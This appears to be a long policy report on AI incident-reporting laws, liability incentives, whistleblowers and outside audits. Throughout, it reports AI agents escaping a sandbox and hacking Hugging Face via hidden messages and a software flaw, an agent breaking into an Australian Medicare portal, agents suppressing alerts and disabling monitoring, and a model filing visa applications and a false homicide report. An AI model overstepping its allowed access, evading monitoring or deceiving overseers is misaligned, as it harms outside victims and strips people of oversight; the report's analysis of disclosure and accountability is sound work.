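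New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Its thresholds are the same as California's, but developers get only 72 hours to report an incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* starts the 72 hours when a company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so the company cannot wait for its investigation to finish.

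New York will also have a dedicated office, paid for by the large developers, that can write further rules. Those developers must register with it and name their main owners. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the registration portal is already open and that the state attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17. Unlike California's law, New York's has no whistleblower protections.

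Earlier versions of both states' laws were stricter. Late amendments to SB 53 cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, and the bill no longer covered some incidents that had not caused harm, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version also required yearly independent audits from 2030. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had fines of up to $30 million and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Illinois has since gone further than either state by requiring audits.

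### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must notify the Commission, test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

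The Commission published the details in a Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can use it to show that it is obeying the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under the Code, a company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

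| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 calculations | Over 10^26 calculations | Over 10^25 for the strictest duties |
| What the public sees | Safety framework, and risk summaries at release | Same as California | Summary of training data, and under the Code some summaries of safety documents |
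| What only the government sees | Incident reports, and summaries of risk from internal use | Same as California | Incident reports and technical documentation, and under the Code full safety reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
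| Can victims sue for a breach of the law? | No | No | No |

A European regulator should learn more about a model than the public does, because signatories give it their full safety reports and have to publish summaries only where this helps assess or reduce the risk. In California, the public can read the risk summaries, but state officials see little more about a released model than anyone else does.

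### What the laws leave out

None of these laws gives a victim the right to sue because a company broke it. In California and New York, only the attorney general can bring a case against a company for failing to file a report or follow its framework. Victims keep their ordinary rights, as they do in Illinois. New York's act also preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. In Europe, a company's breach of a safety rule can help a victim prove that a product was defective.

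The incident reports would be more useful to victims than the frameworks, but California and New York exempt them from public records laws. The public will get a yearly summary without company names, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed report on an unfixed flaw would help attackers. But the exemption has no time limit, so the report stays secret after the flaw is fixed. To see it, a victim would have to sue first and then demand the company's copy.

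Companies can also redact trade secrets from what they publish, but both states require them to describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years. Some developers object even to modest disclosure. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires AI companies to describe their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025).

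The fines in California and New York, like those in Illinois, are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that has to pay it. Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents too, but neither state sets a fine for those that don't.

Another weakness is that the thresholds measure computing power, not what a model can do. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025) quotes a projection that about 30 models would pass 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030 if trends continued. If developers learn to get more from the same computing power, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and the law would not cover it. California's technology department must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after.

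### Would the July break-in have counted?

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same way. The theft of a model or a loss of control over one counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring or other controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

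OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so deception is the only reporting category left. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and the exception for tests might not apply because the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could argue that using hidden messages and a software flaw is not deception, or that the incident did not show a higher risk of catastrophe. A company makes this judgment itself before any official hears about the incident.

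The law would have been most useful in late May, when an agent first reached the internet through Artifactory. A report then might have led someone outside OpenAI to ask why the tests were continuing. But OpenAI would probably have had no duty to report it, because nobody had been hurt and the agent had not yet broken into anything. The late amendments to SB 53 widened this gap by tying more of the definition to actual injury.

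In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. This behavior fits the deception category better. California's lawsuit mentions the incident, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Whether OpenAI had to report it to the state would depend on whether the agents meant to deceive anyone, which is hard to establish for a model, and on how much their actions raised the risk of catastrophe.

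Europe's Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is injured, so it comes closer to covering the July break-in. But the AI Act mostly applies to models that a company puts on the European market, so it may not cover an unreleased prototype.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 is a good test of reporting deadlines, because documents tabled in Australia's parliament give the dates. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, the agent hacked into a site that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, early on June 19. It retrieved public and non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that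 it had reached patient records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and noticed the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

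Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24 and said OpenAI had taken "way too long". OpenAI said it had spent the time after discovering the breach "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Albanese said Altman admitted the company's procedures were not good enough.

The email came 83 days after the breach. About 54 of those days passed before OpenAI knew of the breach, according to its records, and the other 29 came afterwards. A 72-hour deadline could have removed most of the 29 days but none of the 54, because it starts only when a company learns of the incident. Better monitoring would have shortened the delay more than faster reporting.

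The American laws probably would not have applied even to the 29 days. The breach injured nobody, so it may not have counted as a critical safety incident. If it did, OpenAI would have had to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, not the Australians. Neither state's law requires a developer to notify the victim, except perhaps in the 24-hour cases, where the developer reports to whichever authority is appropriate.

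Once Australian officials understood the email, disclosure worked fairly well. They closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). The government set up a taskforce, began to examine whether OpenAI had committed a crime, and now has a stronger argument for the AI safety law it plans to introduce in 2027. But for twelve weeks, anyone else who found the flaw could have attacked the site the same way.

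### What companies publish when nobody makes them

On September 16, six days after its email to Services Australia, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases that apparently did not include the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that cases affecting outsiders go on a "Slow Track", on which OpenAI intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible. The delay can protect a victim that has not yet fixed its systems, but it also means the public hears first about the cases that did the least harm to other people.

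OpenAI had published 19 cases by October 16, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. IBTimes UK reported that the company told California about more than 80 losses of control. The two numbers may not measure the same thing, and a single case may cover several incidents. Still, a state investigation seems to have revealed more than voluntary publication did.

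An Anthropic test model submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through a public form on the State Department's website. The department processed none of them, and the model did not break into its systems, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. In a separate incident, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide. Anthropic found the incidents in late September and then told the authorities, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. As in Australia, much of the delay in reporting came before the company knew about the incidents. Anthropic also published a report, but did not name the other government agencies involved.

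The White House's task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, responded in October by telling all AI companies to promptly report incidents involving their models and repair the damage. Its leaders called this a national security duty and warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They did not explain which incidents count, how many days companies have to report them, how the task force would check, or what would happen to a company that did not report an incident. The demand may still have some effect, because the government can put pressure on companies in other ways, such as withholding contracts.

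*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on October 15. Defence undersecretary Emil Michael, one of its leaders, is to build a reporting system to warn the government early of breaches and hacks. The task force has until about mid-February to decide how the government should handle the technology.

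A federal system could replace part of the state systems. Both California and New York can let a company meet its reporting duty by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is roughly as strict or stricter. New York would still get copies of the reports, but California's law does not require them.

### Do companies follow their own frameworks?

SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety framework. Before that, a framework was a voluntary promise, and companies sometimes interpreted the wording loosely. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the safety documentation about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental, but the public could already use the model. Under SB 53, a developer must publish its report by the day it makes a model available, whatever it calls the release.

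*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on the promises they made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. For protecting models from theft, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could judge only what companies made public, so a company with good security that it never described would also score zero. The study is therefore better evidence that companies disclose little than that they break promises.

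Voluntary disclosure has not grown steadily either. Developers averaged 58 points out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The researchers at Stanford and other universities who compile the index changed its criteria between those years, which explains some of the fall.

An early dispute under SB 53 shows how hard it can be to enforce rules that developers write for themselves. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company's framework required extra safeguards for such a model. OpenAI answered that the framework required them only if a model could also work by itself for long periods. The Midas Project could not take the question to court because only the attorney general can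 sue.

A vague framework is also safer for the company. If a company promises to monitor every cybersecurity test, missing one is a violation, but a violation is hard to prove if it only promises to monitor tests "where appropriate". Fines for breaking promises may therefore lead companies to promise less, unless someone else sets a minimum. New York's new office might set one through its power to write rules, and the state has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University that will help review the frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

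Companies can still face legal claims under older laws over their public promises. California accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public, citing, among other examples, the company's assurances of strict controls and constant oversight during testing, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither of the state's two claims depends on whether the July break-in was a critical safety incident.

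### What happened when factories had to publish their pollution

The Toxics Release Inventory is the best-known success of mandatory disclosure. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress required American factories to report each year how much they released of each of several hundred toxic chemicals. The law set no limits on pollution, but anyone could look up a factory and compare it with others. Over roughly the next decade, reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list fell by nearly half.

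Investors seem to have played a part. James Hamilton found in 1995 that companies in the first set of data, published in 1989, lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day it came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in 1997 that the companies whose share prices fell most went on to cut their emissions by more than others in their industries. Investors in 1989 may have been estimating future fines and clean-up costs, in which case publicity worked partly because companies were liable. That would reconcile these results with the finding by Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly that polluters lose only about as much market value as they pay in legal penalties.

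Some of the reported improvement was not real. Factories had to report a chemical only if they used more than a certain amount, so a factory that dropped just below the threshold could disappear from the data and keep polluting. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that this could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared companies' reports with government air monitors in 2006 and found that large reported drops did not always match what the monitors measured. Federal rules on air pollution also became stricter during the 1990s. Disclosure probably reduced pollution, but by much less than half.

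Like the factories, AI developers report on themselves under laws that have thresholds. Regulators could check the factories' reports against air monitors, but they have nothing similar for what happens inside an AI company.

### Restaurant grades and data breaches

Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that the grades cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20%, and their study became a standard example in arguments for disclosure. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the question with more data. A salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before grading began. As it faded, illness also fell in nearby counties that had no grades, and the researchers found no good evidence that the grades had made any difference.

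The grades may have failed because they gave diners little information. In an earlier study of several cities and counties, Ho found that almost every restaurant in San Diego got an A, and that in New York a restaurant's score on one inspection poorly predicted its score on the next. A restaurant that already has an A cannot earn a better grade by becoming cleaner. AI companies' frameworks may have a similar problem, since each company chooses its own thresholds and can usually report that it met them.

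Laws on data breaches are a closer comparison with AI incident reports. Since 2003 American states have required companies to tell people when someone steals their personal data. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared states before and after they adopted these laws, and estimated in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1% on average. The effect is modest, but breach notices go straight to the people at risk, who can cancel a card or watch their accounts. Australia's officials could also act once they knew about the flaw in the Medicare site. California's and New York's AI laws require developers to notify a state office instead.

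The factories also reported their data in a common unit, which AI disclosures lack. Anyone could compare two plants by how many pounds of a chemical they released. Nobody can yet compare OpenAI's 80 losses of control with Anthropic's 20 visa applications, because the companies ran different tests and searched their records in different ways. If regulators published only each company's total, the company that searched hardest would seem the most dangerous, which would give its rivals a reason not to search.

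## Does the threat of lawsuits make developers hide what they know?

The threat of lawsuits can give developers a reason not to investigate harm done by their models, or to keep quiet about what they find, even though it is meant to make them careful. A developer that searches its records may find evidence that its victims could use in court. If it doesn't search, the victims may never learn who harmed them.

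### The price of finding out

Ramakrishnan defends negligence law against most of its critics but thinks this side effect is serious. A company's own research can help a plaintiff show that its product caused an injury. It can also show that managers knew about the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have faced the same temptation for decades. Customers and journalists also punish bad news, so companies would have some reason to avoid it even if nobody could sue.

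The problem is worse for AI than for most products. Federal agencies can make carmakers and chemical companies test for dangers and report them. No federal agency has similar power over AI developers, and state laws mostly let developers decide what to test for. Outsiders can also study a chemical in their own laboratories, but few have the expertise and access to study a frontier model, so if its developer doesn't look for a danger, there may be nobody else who can.

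Suppose a developer's agents have broken into several companies' computers and done $50 million of damage, and the developer hasn't noticed. The flaw that let the agents out will cause another $100 million of damage unless someone fixes it. Searching the logs would cost $1 million and reveal the break-ins and the flaw in time to prevent the further damage. Victims who hear nothing from the developer have a 20% chance of tracing the damage to it, and those who trace it win in court.

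| What the developer expects to pay | It never searches | It searches, fixes the flaw and says nothing | It searches, fixes the flaw and tells the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | $30 million | $11 million | $51 million |
| Four times the damages if it knew and said nothing | $30 million | $41 million | $51 million |

With ordinary damages, the developer's cheapest choice is to search for the flaw, fix it and keep quiet. This outcome is better than Ramakrishnan's argument might suggest, because the fix prevents the second round of damage. But the first victims recover on average only a fifth of what they lost.

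If juries quadruple the damages when they learn that a company knew about a flaw and said nothing, as they might with punitive damages, the company's cheapest choice is never to look for flaws. The flaw then causes another $100 million of harm. Punishing companies for hiding flaws but not for failing to find them can therefore make things worse.

### Would strict liability help?

Under negligence law, a victim needs evidence that the company was careless, so companies have a reason not to create such evidence. Strict liability would weaken that incentive, because victims could win without proving carelessness. Some of the incentive would remain, since juries that see evidence of bad behaviour would still award more for pain and suffering and might add punitive damages. A legislature could abolish both kinds of damages, but Ramakrishnan thinks that would reduce deterrence too much.

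Strict liability also gives the company more to lose from any record that connects its model to the harm, because the victim has to prove only that the model caused it. In the example, a careful developer that told its victims that its model had harmed them would owe them nothing under a negligence rule but $50 million under strict liability.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to run a new model on its own computers, where it can log what users do, or let anyone download it. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy for a cyberattack, the victims will probably struggle to show which model the criminal used. The developer therefore has a legal reason to allow downloads, even though they make the model easier to misuse. Negligence law also gives it a reason not to, since a jury might call that choice careless, but strict liability gives it no such reason.

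This is a good argument against expecting strict liability to solve the problem, though a legislature could reduce the problem in other ways. The record-keeping rules in the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would discourage a company from deleting evidence, but they wouldn't help if the company never ran the tests that would produce it.

### Can a jury punish a company for not looking?

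A company can be negligent for failing to investigate the dangers of its products. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a case about an insulation worker who became ill from asbestos, a federal appeals court held that manufacturers must test their products and know what an expert would know about them. A company that avoided testing for fear of what it might find could also face punitive damages, if the victim could prove that motive.

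The lawsuits against OpenAI suggest that testing helps a defendant as well as a plaintiff. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI said it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. The Raines say OpenAI rushed the testing. Both sides treat good testing as a defence, so a company that had done none would be in a worse position in front of a jury.

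The victim would still have to show that looking would have prevented the harm, but courts sometimes relax that requirement. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard and lacked the warning sign the law required in place of one. Nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A court could apply the same reasoning to a developer that ran its agents without monitoring them.

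A jury can only consider cases that reach it, though. In the example, four out of five victims never find out whom to sue. Companies can also look for problems in ways that leave little evidence for a plaintiff to find.

### How lawyers run breach investigations

When hackers steal a company's data, the company needs to know how they got in, and its customers may sue. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods examined how the threat of lawsuits affects the investigation. Their qualitative study drew on more than sixty interviews with people such as lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. They found that lawyers now direct much of the response to a breach, mainly because companies expect them to keep the findings confidential if there is a lawsuit.

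Two rules of evidence make this possible. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communication between a lawyer and a client about legal advice, and work-product immunity protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Neither covers an ordinary technical report. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, protection depends partly on whether an outside lawyer hired and supervised the investigators, who paid them, and whether they worked with anyone else.

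In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report on a data breach that affected about 100 million Americans. The bank had shared the report with around fifty employees, four regulators and its accountants, which suggested that it had an ordinary business use. A company that wants to protect its next report therefore has a reason to keep it from the engineers who could fix the problem and the regulators who could warn others. Schwarcz and colleagues found that some lawyers discourage investigators from recommending improvements, or from writing a report at all.

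Interviews are a good way to learn how lawyers behave, but they can't show how many later breaches that behaviour caused. The study also concerns companies that hackers attacked, whereas in July OpenAI's own agents did the hacking.

OpenAI's response to the July break-in only partly fits the pattern. It published a good deal, but only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, and California alleges that it gave the state much less. The state is also using OpenAI's count of its losses of control against it, so a lawyer at another company could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to keep such a count.

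The think tank FDD (2026) makes a similar prediction about Gold Eagle, a federal programme in which AI developers and others share information about software flaws and how models behave. FDD expects companies to hesitate if sharing could expose them to liability or damage their reputations. This is weaker evidence than the interviews because it is a forecast, and FDD wants legal protection for the programme.

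### Learning from pilots

Aviation encourages people to report mistakes by protecting them when they do. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood how low they could safely fly. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident a few weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

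Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes and dangers in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system because it has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can punish them, but it normally won't fine or suspend a person who reported within ten days if the violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident. People send in roughly 100,000 reports a year.

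Aviation's reporting system protects individuals from losing money or their licences over a near miss, but the airline stays liable for accidents, and the families of crash victims can still sue it. A similar system for AI could protect an engineer who reported that an agent had reached the internet, while leaving the developer liable for any damage the agent then did.

Protecting companies is riskier. The FAA has a separate programme under which airlines can avoid fines by disclosing and correcting their own violations. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It then kept flying them for several days with an FAA supervisor's knowledge, and some had cracks. Two FAA inspectors reported what had happened and testified to Congress in 2008. Southwest agreed to pay $7.5 million in 2009.

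If the developer in the example owed nothing for harm it reported, telling the victims would cost it only the $1 million for the search. That would be its cheapest choice, but the victims would bear the whole $50 million loss. The developer would also have less reason to prevent the break-in, because it would expect a $50 million break-in to cost it $1 million, instead of the $11 million it expects with ordinary damages.

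Another approach is to investigate without assigning blame. Australia has set up a Cyber Incident Review Board to do this for serious incidents, but according to Lawfare, a site about law and national security, the board's approach to liability will limit its impact. An American board that the government disbanded in 2025 did assign blame. In its 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service, it called the company's security culture inadequate, although Microsoft had cooperated. Companies may tell a board more if it doesn't assign blame, but the public may learn less from its reports.

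### The White House's November advice

In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force threatened developers over late reporting. On November 12, it advised agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian article that relays a Bloomberg report, attributes this to an unnamed official, who said agencies' standards for acting against companies may be out of date and may discourage them from sharing information.

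Reports differ on whom the advice would protect. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. Marchive (2026), in *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix*, describes relief for AI companies whose models carry out the attacks. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* says the task force wants banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Geller quotes the task force as referring to organisations that until recently "had reasonable protections in place", which seems to fit Hugging Face better than OpenAI.

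Legal relief is easier to justify for victims than for the company whose agents did the damage. Hugging Face recorded much of what its attacker did, and a victim that fears a fine for weak security may keep such records to itself. Relief for the company responsible would remove one of the few federal threats it faces. According to Shorouk News, the Federal Trade Commission had prepared the way for legal action over the safety of AI products a few weeks earlier.

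Either way, the advice concerns federal agencies, not the courts, so it would not stop California, Florida or an injured person from suing. In the example, telling the victims would lead to expensive lawsuits, so the developer would still keep quiet even if it knew no agency would fine it.

The task force also left a lot undecided. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026) notes that the government's statement did not specify which sectors would have to report or whether reporting would be voluntary. The statement also did not explain how the new protection would relate to a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. Congress had extended that law in September only until early December, according to IBTimes UK. Even if companies did report, the public might not learn much, because the administration's September framework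 for advanced models had no process for reporting incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### Making silence more expensive

Ramakrishnan suggests the opposite approach. A legislature could make a developer pay extra, to the victim or to the government, if the developer loses a lawsuit over harm that it did not discover and disclose, or did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose. Unlike ordinary punitive damages, this would also cover companies that never looked for the harm.

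Suppose the developer in the example had to pay six times the damages if it failed to search or failed to tell the victims. It would expect to pay $180 million if it never searched and $61 million if it searched and said nothing. Telling the victims would still cost $51 million, the cheapest choice. The victims would also be fully compensated, unlike under a rule that excused harm the developer had reported.

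The penalty needed to make a developer disclose harm depends on how easily victims can trace it. If victims had a 5% chance of tracing the harm instead of 20%, the developer would stay quiet unless the penalty was more than twenty times the damages. Few courts would allow a private plaintiff to collect that much in punitive damages, so some of the money would probably have to be a fine. A company that could not pay the extra amount would be less afraid of it. Extra damages could also make companies report even trivial events to protect themselves. That would be a nuisance, but a regulator could probably cope with too many reports more easily than too few.

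Ramakrishnan also suggests extra penalties, or personal liability for officers and directors, if a catastrophe happens after a developer fails to use a precaution that a comparable developer was using. This would give companies a reason to study their rivals' safety work, but also a reason to agree among themselves not to adopt expensive precautions.

He doubts that any of these changes would be enough. In a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, he argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed rules might be premature. He has changed his mind because dangerous capabilities are now emerging, and he wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks. The example gives some support to this, because a developer that had to investigate and could not hide the results would have fewer ways to profit from staying silent.

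The most sensible combination may be to protect individuals who report near misses, waive fines for companies that report promptly, and leave victims' right to compensation alone. Companies that kept quiet would pay more. Schwarcz and colleagues propose something similar for data breaches. They would keep investigators' work confidential, whether or not a lawyer hired them, but require companies to disclose specific facts about what happened.

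### What insiders can say

Employees may know what a company has chosen not to write down or publish. Lawsuits make that knowledge more valuable and give the company more reason to control it.

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish employees for reporting a catastrophic danger if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, or that the company has broken the law. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or somebody inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

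SB 53 does not protect an employee who tells a journalist or, it seems, an outside evaluator such as METR. An OpenAI employee who saw an agent reach the internet in May 2026 might also have found it hard to show a specific danger of catastrophe. The European Union's general whistleblower directive also covers breaches of the AI Act. It can protect people who go public if they first reported through official channels and nobody acted.

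Contracts can silence former employees. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to agree never to criticise the company or admit that the agreement existed, and had threatened to take back their shares if they refused. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat, and the company released former employees from the agreements. A month later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns with the public when no better channel existed.

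OpenAI had also fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said he shared a safety document with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, and that the company also resented his warnings to its board about security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

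### The October dismissals

In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during its investigation of the July break-in. According to his post in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Korbak believes the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety groups, and he denies leaking its intellectual property.

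On October 8 the three dismissed researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They feared the dismissals would discourage staff from speaking openly, and asked the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. They also wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

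OpenAI replied the next day that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and did not usually discuss individual cases. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the statement at length, including a promise to embed outside assessors and announce the details within weeks.

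Parts of the public record support each side. The three researchers had publicly criticised the pace or safety of AI development while they worked at OpenAI. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak had even written that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy to be allowed to say so. That suggests OpenAI tolerated open criticism. But all three worked on subjects that were awkward for the company, and it fired them together, weeks after METR's unflattering report.

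Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can mishandle confidential information and also be inconvenient to the company. Companies have good reasons to protect some information, including details of flaws that attackers could use. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's reasons were good unless it publishes its findings or the researchers take it to court, where a judge could order both sides to produce their evidence.

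The effect on other employees depends only partly on who is right. OpenAI has not described what the three shared or which rule it believes they broke, so anyone there who works with an outside evaluator has to guess how much it is safe to say.

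## Can outside auditors be independent of the companies they check?

An outside auditor could uncover information that a developer's employees are afraid to disclose or that its lawyers prefer to keep out of writing. Frontier developers have begun giving a few outsiders access, but the developers usually choose these outsiders, decide what they may see and have a say in what they publish.

### What an AI audit examines

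Financial auditors check a company's accounts against its records and publish an opinion that investors can use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar audits for AI safety. Auditors would check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and whether the developer follows its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse of models, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

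Auditors would examine the company as well as its models. Before the July break-in, a test of OpenAI's models alone would have shown only that they were good at hacking. An auditor who could also examine the company could have asked about the sandbox, the unused monitoring software and how warnings were handled.

Auditors need much more access than the public has. Brundage and colleagues want them to see inside the models, learn how the company trains them and divides up its computing power, read the records of its safety decisions and interview its staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise anything too sensitive for even those members to read.

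The proposal defines four "AI Assurance Levels" of increasing depth. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly vouch for only a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's word and assesses the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so even a good audit today might miss deception.

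Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days, because developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state what each finding depends on and withdraw it when that changes. Auditors would also review a company after a major release or a serious incident, and use software to watch for changes in between.

The paper has 48 authors, and many work for organisations that assess AI companies or would like to. They stand to gain from more auditing, but they also know from experience what companies refuse to show.

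### Three weeks inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, the groups that investigated the July break-in, have also tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. Each sent one researcher from July 21 to August 11, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site, and the devices OpenAI gave them never left the premises.

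The reviewers found several weaknesses, which METR (2026) calls novel. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. The company was already expanding its monitoring during the review, and it says the findings strengthened the expanded system. That is probably true, although outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

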